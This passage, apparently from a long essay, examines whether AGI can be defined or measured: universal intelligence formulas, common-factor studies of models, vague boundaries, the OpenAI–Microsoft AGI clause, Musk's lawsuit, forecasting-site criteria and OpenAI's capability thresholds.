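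Chalmers's method also works for many practical questions. A hospital can test whether a system reads X-rays better than its radiologists without having a view on AGI. But the method avoids the question of whether a system is AGI. Chalmers also warns that capacities which go together in people may not go together in machines, so a comparison of one capacity tells us little about others until someone has checked the link.

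He makes another point that counts against a single number. Even if a measure of intelligence ranked all systems correctly, we could rescale it, for instance by taking logarithms, and keep the order while changing the distances between systems. Good's argument might then succeed with one scale and fail with the other. Claims that one system is twice as intelligent as another, or halfway to AGI, also depend on the scale, and a correct ranking gives no reason to prefer one scale over another.

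### One formula for every agent

The most ambitious attempt to defend a single number comes from Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI, and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would apply to any agent, whether human, animal or machine. They start from their informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into this formula:

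Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in the set E

- π is the agent, which Legg and Hutter treat as a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, which sends the agent observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate, and in which the total reward is never more than 1.
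- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the "reference machine". A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string usually has no short description.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
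- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Some such weights are necessary because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. If an IQ test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 for the fifth, but we don't think a person who answers 58 is showing unusual insight. The weights also avoid the no-free-lunch problem, because once some environments count for more than others, some agents can do better than others overall.

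The formula's scores match common sense about narrow programs. IBM's Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess is one fairly complex environment with a tiny weight and Deep Blue does nothing useful in any other. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher, because it can learn a little in almost any environment.

Nobody can compute the score exactly, since no program can find K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) tries to make the idea usable, but acknowledges that building a practical test from it is not straightforward. Critics also object to the weights. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial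 Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to decision-making, but rejects simplicity as a basis for the weights.

The choice of reference machine causes the most serious problem. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so different machines assign different complexities to the same environment. Legg and Hutter thought this hardly mattered, because any such machine can run another's programs through a translator, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length to any complexity. But each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so even a 20-bit translator could change a weight by a factor of about a million.

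The choice of machine can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, there are only two environments, a maze and a market. On one machine the maze takes 2 bits to describe and the market takes 6, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/64. Agent P earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in the market, while agent Q earns 0.1 in the maze and 0.9 in the market. P's intelligence is then about 0.23 and Q's is about 0.04. On a machine where the market takes 2 bits and the maze takes 6, the two agents swap scores.

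*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that scores can depend almost entirely on the choice of reference machine. AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Hutter, gets the highest possible score by construction when the same machine is used to define and score it. With an unfortunate choice of machine, it scores close to the lowest possible when a different machine is used for scoring. Any rule that a computer can follow, such as always pressing the left-hand button, can score close to the highest possible if the scoring machine is chosen to suit it.

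The construction gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent keeps pressing the left-hand button, but permanently stops giving reward once it presses anything else. An agent that takes these weights as its beliefs will keep pressing the button unless it expects very little reward from doing so, and will never find out whether the punishment was real. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective" and depends on the choice of machine. One could look for a natural machine, for instance one that needs only a short translator to run on some standard machine. But *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) observes that this only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine.

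Another result in the same paper is the extreme form of Kelly's complaint. Across all the environments that a computer could simulate, no agent beats any other outright, so the partial order can't even put AIXI above a thermostat. This is because for any agent, however stupid, somebody can describe a world that rewards exactly what that agent does and nothing else. But nobody cares how well a system would do in such a world. If we consider only tasks that people care about, some agents do beat others outright, but someone has to choose those tasks because the formula doesn't specify them.

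### Do the abilities of AI models go together?

Kelly's objection would matter less if abilities tended to rise and fall together, because one mind would then more often be better than another at everything. If scores on ten abilities follow a bell curve and every pair of abilities has the same correlation, the chance that one of two random minds is better at all ten is about 0.2% when the correlation is zero, 18% when it is 0.5, and about 60% when it is 0.9.

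Human abilities tend to be correlated, and psychologists call the common factor behind this pattern *g*. It is less certain that *g* is a real property of the mind. Chalmers notes that the idea is widely accepted, but cites the statistician Cosma Shalizi's argument that *g* is a statistical artefact. If every test draws on many small abilities, and different tests share some of them, the scores will be correlated even if no single ability underlies them all.

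In 2024, Dragan Ilić and Gilles Gignac looked for a common factor in the results of 591 language models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. Models with more parameters also tended to score higher on the common factor, though the gains became smaller as models grew. Many public models are modified copies of one another, so the sample contains fewer than 591 independent cases. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the common factor reflects something like intelligence or only achievement, meaning how much a model has learned.

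The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives each model a single number. It assumes that each model has one level of capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, s, and it chooses the values that best fit the published results:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Epoch's index puts model capability and benchmark difficulty on the same scale, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. This lets Epoch compare two models that never took the same test, as long as results from other models link the tests they did take. But the formula assumes that capability has one dimension, so a high index doesn't show that it does. In 2025 Epoch looked for patterns in the benchmark scores. The strongest was general capability, but a weaker one separated models that were good at agentic tasks and relatively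 poor at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite strengths. Epoch called it "Claudiness", because Anthropic's Claude models had the most of it. You can therefore learn a lot about how a model compares with others from one number, but you will miss some real differences.

A common factor is much less useful for comparing models with people, because it summarises how models differ from each other and so can't show what they all lack. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing memories. If every model in a study scored zero, that ability would have no effect on the common factor, even though it is one of the largest differences between those models and people.

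Even when abilities do vary, a single score can mislead. Imagine three models that score 20, 50 and 80 in mathematics and 10, 20 and 30 in reading a room. The two scores rise together perfectly, so one number is enough to rank the models. But a person who scores 40 in mathematics and 90 in reading a room is behind two of the models at mathematics and far ahead of all three at the other ability, so no position on the models' scale describes her. To put people and models on the same scale, researchers would have to give both the same tests and check that a person and a model with the same overall score also do about equally well on each part.

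A common factor also doesn't show that one ability produces another. Children's vocabulary, running speed and shoe size all increase between the ages of four and fourteen, so they correlate in any group of children of mixed ages, even though bigger feet don't increase a child's vocabulary. Newer AI models similarly tend to have had more data and computing power, which may improve many abilities separately.

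A person can have one ability without another, even if the two go together across a population. Musser reports that people with brain damage may lose language and still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas told him that language and reasoning are not cleanly separated in language models. If he is right, skill with language is better evidence of other abilities in a model than in a person, but researchers would have to study how models work to establish this.

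### Where does AGI begin?

Even if people agreed on the abilities, the scores and the group of humans being compared, the boundary could still be vague. If a system at the 50th percentile of adults counts as AGI, it would be strange to call one at the 49th something entirely different. In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI with driving to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. The region is a clear destination from far away, even though people close to it may disagree about where it begins.

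The comparison is a good one because the vagueness of "the Bay Area" matters more as a driver gets closer. For someone leaving New York, about 2,900 miles away, it hardly matters whether the name means San Francisco or San Jose, because the 50 or so miles between them are less than 2% of the drive. But from Gilroy, about 30 miles south of San Jose, San Francisco is more than twice as far away as San Jose. A driver there could say that she has arrived, because Gilroy is in one of the nine counties usually counted as the Bay Area, or that she has half an hour or well over an hour to go. Altman, Chen and Brockman, who gave three different answers about OpenAI's progress within about ten days, could be in a similar position.

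Irving's comparison is a good argument that a vague term can still have meaning. San Francisco is in the Bay Area and Chicago isn't, even if it's unclear whether Gilroy is. Similarly, a chess engine is clearly not AGI, and a machine that could do everything better than every person clearly would be. A forecaster in 2010 could also talk sensibly about AGI without choosing between the 50th and the 60th percentile, because the gap between them was tiny compared with how far AI was from either.

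The comparison with a car driving to San Francisco works less well for systems with uneven abilities, because a car is in only one place at a time. An AI system can be well past San Francisco in mathematics and still in Nevada in memory. There is then no single answer to how far it has left to go, which is the same problem that arises in ranking minds.

It also assumes that everyone is heading in roughly the same direction. Someone who follows OpenAI's charter might train a system on as many kinds of paid work as possible, while someone who follows Chollet might try to make it learn more from less data. Progress toward one of these goals might not bring a system closer to the other. So far, the models that got better at office work have also got better at Chollet's puzzles, so the two directions have not been completely different, but that might not continue.

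People who need an answer about a case near a vague boundary can draw a line. The regional transport agency covers the nine counties, so it plans for Gilroy but not for Santa Cruz, about 30 miles away. The land doesn't change at the county line, but the line is useful because everyone can find it on a map and the agency didn't move it to suit one driver. Goertzel told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point", and he is right that nothing special has to happen when a system passes it. People could still use it as a line if they fixed it beforehand. Without such a line, there is no correct answer about whether a borderline system is AGI, and more testing won't produce one.

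### Who decides which abilities count?

Vagueness concerns where to draw the line, but people can also disagree about what they are measuring. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", such as art and democracy. People argue endlessly about how to apply them, and not just because they misunderstand each other. He imagined a sport in which the champions are the team that plays best, not the team with the most wins. One team is the fastest, another has the best control and a third puts the most spin on the ball. Their supporters can agree about every fact and still disagree about who the champions are, because calling a team "the champions" praises it as well as describing it.

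"Intelligence" fits Gallie's description fairly well, because it is a term of praise and covers many abilities that people value differently. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* uses Gallie to predict that better evidence about what AI systems can do won't be enough to end the dispute over AGI. The paper leaves open whether the concept meets all of Gallie's conditions, including that the rivals recognise a common example. The human mind is a possible example, but LeCun denies that even it is general.

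Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues develop the point about values in two papers. In *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), they compare definitions of AGI and argue that many present ethical and political choices as if they were technical ones. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), written with further colleagues, lists this among six traps for researchers who pursue AGI. It recommends setting more specific and varied goals, and giving more kinds of people a say in choosing them.

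OpenAI's charter illustrates their point. It counts economically valuable work, which would presumably include a nurse's paid care of a stranger but might not include a daughter's unpaid care of her father, although the two do much the same things. No experiment could show that this is the correct way to count. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar choice when they weight speed and reasoning equally.

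But value-laden concepts such as health can still have usable criteria. In 2017 American heart specialists lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80. This raised the share of American adults classed as having the condition from about a third to nearly half, without any change in their health. European guidelines kept the old threshold. Choosing between the two is partly a judgement about values, because it means weighing the strokes that treatment would prevent against the cost and side effects for people who would never have had one. Once a threshold is chosen, though, two nurses with different values should get the same result when they check a patient against it.

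Criteria can also reflect bad values. Until 1973 the American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder, and a psychiatrist could apply that classification consistently and still do harm. Critics could attack the classification because the association had published it, and they won partly by questioning whether it was right to call something a disorder because other people disapproved of it. This supports what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say about who should take part in setting goals for AI. It also suggests that written criteria make such arguments easier, since an expert who announces that AGI has arrived without giving criteria leaves critics much less to attack.

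The comparison with health is imperfect. Nearly everyone wants to avoid pain and early death, which limits how far reasonable people can disagree about what it is to be healthy, but there is no similar agreement about what AGI is for. So we should expect several lasting standards for AGI, and anyone who gives a verdict will have to say which one they used. An evaluator can report whether a system meets the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, but can't claim that the evidence alone shows that everyone should adopt that standard.

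### When is a plain yes or no justified?

We can sometimes give a verdict without naming the standard behind it. One way philosophers deal with vague words is to treat a sentence as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise, and false if it is false on all of them. "Chicago is in the Bay Area" is false on every acceptable boundary, while "Gilroy is in the Bay Area" is true on some and false on others, so it is neither true nor false until we say which boundary we mean.

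The partial order ranks one system above another only when it is at least as good on every ability and better on at least one. Such a system has the higher weighted average under any set of positive weights, so people would agree on the ranking whatever their values. If it is behind on even one ability, somebody could reverse the result by putting nearly all the weight on that ability. People who agree that no ability deserves more than, say, 40% of the weight can also rank some pairs of systems that the partial order leaves unranked.

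By this standard, the chess program Stockfish is simply not AGI. A robot would simply be AGI if it learned as quickly as any person from as little experience, did every job at least as well as the best people in it, and remembered what it had learned. GPT-6 Astra is a case like Gilroy. It barely meets the first stage of Forrester's definition and probably fails the list that Hendrycks and colleagues use, and neither is an absurd way to understand the term. A yes or no answer about Astra therefore depends on the choice of standard as well as the evidence, so anyone who gives one should say which standard they used.

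People would still disagree about which standards are acceptable, but they can rule out some without agreeing on the best one. Huang's standard of March 2026, a single app briefly worth a billion dollars, is a good candidate to rule out, because hardly anyone uses "general" to mean that.

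## What have contracts, courts and forecasters done when they needed an answer?

Researchers can use different standards for AGI as long as they say which one they mean. But two companies whose contract terms change when AGI arrives need a single answer, because both have to act on it. A judge asked for a ruling also needs one, as does a website that has promised to score people's forecasts.

### The AGI clause

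OpenAI and Microsoft first tied a contract to AGI in 2019. Microsoft invested $1 billion and supplied computing power in exchange for access to OpenAI's technology, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. But OpenAI said it would license only "some of our pre-AGI technologies" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). If OpenAI built an AGI, which was supposed to benefit everyone, Microsoft would have no commercial rights to it.

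Microsoft's contract with OpenAI became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in a trial. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) shows that the contract repeats the definition in OpenAI's charter almost word for word. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft was reportedly worried that it would declare this too early. By letting one side decide, the companies avoided what could have been years of argument about whether a system that did only office work met the definition.

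According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, which cites the news site The Information, the companies agreed in 2023 that an AGI also had to generate returns of around $100 billion for early investors. That was the most those investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to earn. The rule made some commercial sense, because Microsoft would keep its rights until the technology could generate the returns Microsoft had been promised.

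The profit test would still have been hard to apply. In the wording that Willison quotes, a system needs only "the ability to generate" the profits, so someone would have had to estimate future earnings. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. The quoted wording also sets no time limit. A system that could earn $5 billion a year would need 20 years to reach the total, while one that could earn $50 billion would need two. And if a rival started selling an equally good model at half the price, OpenAI's system would be further from AGI by this test, even though its abilities hadn't changed.

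### From an expert panel to fixed dates

In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This meant that OpenAI would no longer be the only judge of a claim that benefited it. But Microsoft didn't specify in the announcement who would choose the experts or what definition they would use. OpenAI could also avoid a ruling by not declaring AGI, since the panel would only verify declarations.

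Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had earlier that year scorned the idea of companies claiming an AGI milestone for themselves. The Decoder points out the irony that the two companies then made large payments depend on AGI. Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement in February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it has been achieved were unchanged.

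Two months later the clause was gone. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison read the quoted phrase as the end of the clause. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reports that OpenAI is no longer required to announce AGI and that there is no longer a panel to confirm it.

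| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive rights for Microsoft | Until AGI | None |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

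The change shows that two companies with a lot of money at stake preferred fixed dates, such as the end of 2032, to a verdict on AGI. It doesn't show that AGI is meaningless or far away. The immediate reason for renegotiating was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, which cites The Information. The change also doesn't show that an expert panel would have failed, because OpenAI never declared AGI under the clause. If the clause had lasted until September, the companies' lawyers would have had to decide whether Brockman's remark that he personally thought "we're there" was a declaration.

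The dates also fail to serve the clause's original purpose, which was to keep AGI out of Microsoft's commercial control. Under the new terms, if OpenAI builds an AGI in 2031, Microsoft will have a licence to it, though other companies may get one too.

### Musk asks a court about GPT-4

Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and donated to it, tried to get a court to apply the clause. In February 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in San Francisco. His *Complaint* (Musk, 2024) was mainly about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit mission, but part of it depended on AGI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Battle of the Tech Titans, Musk v. Altman*, a post on a legal blog, quotes that part at length. Musk argued that:

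1. Microsoft's licence covered only technology that OpenAI developed before AGI.
2. GPT-4 was an AGI, so the licence didn't cover it.
3. OpenAI's board was supposed to decide whether the company had reached AGI, but its new members were "ill equipped by design" to do so independently.

Musk therefore asked for "a judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence", according to Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI*.

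Musk's evidence for the second step included the "Sparks" paper, in which Microsoft's own researchers wrote that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an "early (yet still incomplete)" version of an AGI. That is weak support, since an incomplete version of an AGI isn't yet an AGI. Musk also used a much looser definition than the contract did. OpenAI's lawyers, in *Defendants' Application for Complex Designation* (2024), quote him as defining AGI as "having intelligence for a wide variety of tasks like a human", and add that OpenAI's technology doesn't have it. GPT-4 might have met that definition on a generous reading, but it had no real chance of meeting the contract's, because it couldn't do most paid work better than people. Outsiders couldn't compare the two definitions in 2024 because the contract was still secret.

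A court could have decided whether GPT-4 was AGI for the purposes of Microsoft's licence. The US Supreme Court settled a similar question in 1893, when it had to classify tomatoes as fruit or vegetables because importers paid a tariff on vegetables but not on fruit. It ruled that they were vegetables because people ate them with dinner and not as dessert. Botanists went on calling them fruit. A ruling on GPT-4 would likewise have affected who could sell it without giving researchers a reason to change their definitions.

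No court made that ruling. Musk dropped the first suit and filed a new one in federal court in August 2024. The new complaint, Musk (2024), made fifteen claims. The last was for declaratory relief, in which a court formally states the parties' rights. By the trial in spring 2026, only two claims were left, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. They were that OpenAI and its founders had breached a charitable trust and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. The jury could decide both without knowing whether any system was AGI.

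The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and stopped both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI, The Information reports. On 18 May the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) notes that the judge agreed and dismissed the claims, and that the jurors did not rule on the merits of his complaint. They also never reached the question of whether Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The verdict therefore included no finding about GPT-4.

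### Metaculus writes a checklist

Metaculus is a website where people forecast future events and the site scores them afterwards. It can score a forecast only if everyone can tell whether the event has happened, so each question has resolution rules. Its two best-known questions about AGI ask when someone will first build, test and publicly announce a "weakly general" AI system and a "general" one. A single system has to meet every requirement in its column:

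| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who can do the tasks | A typical college-educated person, easily | At least some people |
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a text-only contest | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Language or knowledge | At least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | At least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects |
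| Mathematics or programming | The 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | At least 90% on interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with one answer per problem |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from instructions, using suitable robot hardware |

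A Winograd schema is a sentence such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the system has to say what "it" refers to. The rules also require the system to be unified. For example, it should be able to explain its answer to an exam question or describe what it is doing in the game, so a developer can't simply combine four specialist programs.

Some of the requirements are easy to check. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on a large set of Winograd schemas in 2023, and anyone with access to a newer model can run the same test. Others are open to dispute. GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test, but its conversations lasted five minutes, and the Loebner prize contest has ended. GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in SAT mathematics, well above the 600 that was enough for the 75th percentile in 2016, but a developer that trained its model on much of the internet would struggle to show that the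 data contained fewer than ten SAT exams. A program that OpenAI built in 2018 sometimes found all 24 rooms in the Atari game, but only after far more than 100 hours of play.

Another weakness of the general AI question is that its exam contains errors. Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, checked a sample of the exam's questions and found errors in 57% of those they checked on virology. A system that knew virology perfectly might therefore score below 75% in that subject and fail to meet the forecasting question's criteria, however good it was at everything else. Any rule based on the lowest score carries this risk. Metaculus could avoid it by accepting a corrected version of the exam.

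Either question can resolve in three ways. Someone can demonstrate that a system meets the requirements, its developer can confidently and credibly state that it does, or the question's author and two AI experts he has chosen can settle a dispute by majority vote. The second way gives developers a surprising amount of influence over the result, but they have to claim that the system meets these particular requirements, so a general announcement that AGI has arrived wouldn't be enough.

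In late July 2026, Metaculus's median forecast was August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for general AI, each based on predictions from at least 1,800 people. The first date seems late for a list of requirements that includes a school mathematics exam and a video game from 1984. Forecasters may expect a delay between when a system could meet all four requirements and when somebody shows that it does, because companies have little to gain from making their best models play *Montezuma's Revenge*.

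The requirement that a robot assemble a model Ferrari probably explains much of the four-year gap between the forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the three requirements that don't involve a robot a 95% chance of being met by 2030, and the robot requirement a 40% chance. If these chances are independent, the probability that all four are met is about 34% (0.95³ × 0.40). Better language models might raise the three high figures to 99%, but the total would rise only to about 39%, and it cannot exceed 40% unless the robot figure also rises. A surprising AI result in mathematics should therefore hardly change this forecast, even if it greatly changes the forecaster's opinion of AI.

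### Asking when experts will agree

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, uses a very different rule, based on whether most members of its panel of AI experts agree that AGI exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports forecasts of whether this will happen before 2100, from both the panel and superforecasters, who are people with unusually accurate forecasting records. The question defines AGI as a system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

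The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. A forecaster who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, is giving it only a 40% chance overall of arriving by 2050. So the 2050 median doesn't mean that experts expect AGI by then.

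This rule relies on open-ended judgement instead of benchmarks, so faulty virology questions or the end of a contest can't invalidate it. But forecasters now have to predict people's opinions as well as technology. If a system meets the definition in 2040 but most of the panel accept this only in 2045, after studying how it performs in hundreds of jobs, the right answer is 2045. The result could also depend on who has joined or left the panel by then, especially if opinion is evenly divided.

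The 18-year gap between Metaculus's 2032 and the panel's 2050 doesn't measure how much the two groups disagree about the progress of AI, because they answered different questions. A system could assemble a model car and do well on two benchmarks long before it outperformed the best tenth of lawyers, accountants and architects. The forecasters are also different people, and the later date leaves out the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive this century. To separate these effects, someone would have to put both questions to the same people.

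### Acting on a specific ability

Another approach is to decide what to do without using the word AGI. OpenAI does this in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out what the company will do when a model becomes capable of causing particular kinds of severe harm. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, the level below, and also requires them during development for a model that reaches Critical.

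In August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level, and paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stronger controls. On 1 September it placed Astra at Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. It limited the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and the version most customers use refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI didn't need to decide whether Astra was AGI to take these steps.

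A threshold like this can also be useful before anyone is sure that a model has crossed it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model could break into a power grid, that unrestricted release would then cause $20 billion of damage, and that restricting access would cost $1 billion in lost sales. The expected damage from unrestricted release is $6 billion, so restricting access is worthwhile even though the model probably couldn't break into the grid. A 30% chance of AGI couldn't be used this way under the 2025 contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, because the payments either continued or stopped.

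The cybersecurity threshold covers much less than a verdict on AGI was meant to. Reaching it doesn't show whether Astra can do most jobs, whether OpenAI has fulfilled its mission, or whether a rival is close enough to AGI that OpenAI must keep its promise to stop competing. A program that could break into computers but do nothing else would reach Critical without being general. This suits a safety rule, because an attack on a power station does the same harm whatever else the attacker can do. But a company then needs a separate threshold for each danger, and it may not think of all of them. Anyone who wanted to use "AGI" as a single warning about every kind of danger would lose that.

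Replacing AGI with a narrower term doesn't guarantee a clearer rule. Words such as "many" and "well-defended" still leave room for judgement. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, want to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, but The Decoder reports that they plan to "define what that means" when the time comes.

### Who decides, and who gains?

Aguilera Briones recommends recording who wrote a definition, who certifies that a system meets it and who gains. It also matters who may change the rule:

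| Arrangement | Who wrote the rule | Who certifies | Who gains from a "yes" | Who may change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI clause before October 2025 | OpenAI and Microsoft | OpenAI | OpenAI | The two companies together |
| AGI clause from October 2025 | OpenAI and Microsoft | An expert panel, if OpenAI declares AGI | OpenAI | The two companies together |
| Musk's 2024 request | Musk proposed a definition | A judge | Musk, who had started a rival company | A higher court, on appeal |
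| Metaculus | The questions' authors | The developer, or the author and two experts | Forecasters who expected an early date, and the developer | Metaculus |
| Forecasting Research Institute | The institute | Most of the panel | Forecasters who expected it | The institute |
| OpenAI's Critical level | OpenAI | OpenAI | People whom an attack might have harmed | OpenAI |

OpenAI has the most control over the Critical level, since it writes the rule, applies it and can revise it. It mostly benefits financially from deciding that a model isn't Critical, because a Critical rating means more safeguards and fewer customers for the model's full abilities. That makes its decision about Astra more believable than a declaration of AGI would have been under the old clause, when declaring AGI could have freed OpenAI from obligations to Microsoft. A company may also like to announce that its model is powerful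 enough to be dangerous, though. Because OpenAI's financial interest mostly favors a lower rating, outsiders should worry more about the models it places below Critical, which it also has the least reason to have anyone else check.

An independent certifier helps only if someone other than the interested party can ask for a decision. The expert panel of 2025 had to wait for OpenAI to ask. Marcus and Brundage's bet handles this better. They gain from opposite answers, both have to accept the judges, and the bet has an end date, so neither can avoid a decision by saying nothing. OpenAI and Microsoft could have done something similar by letting either company call the panel and by choosing its members together.
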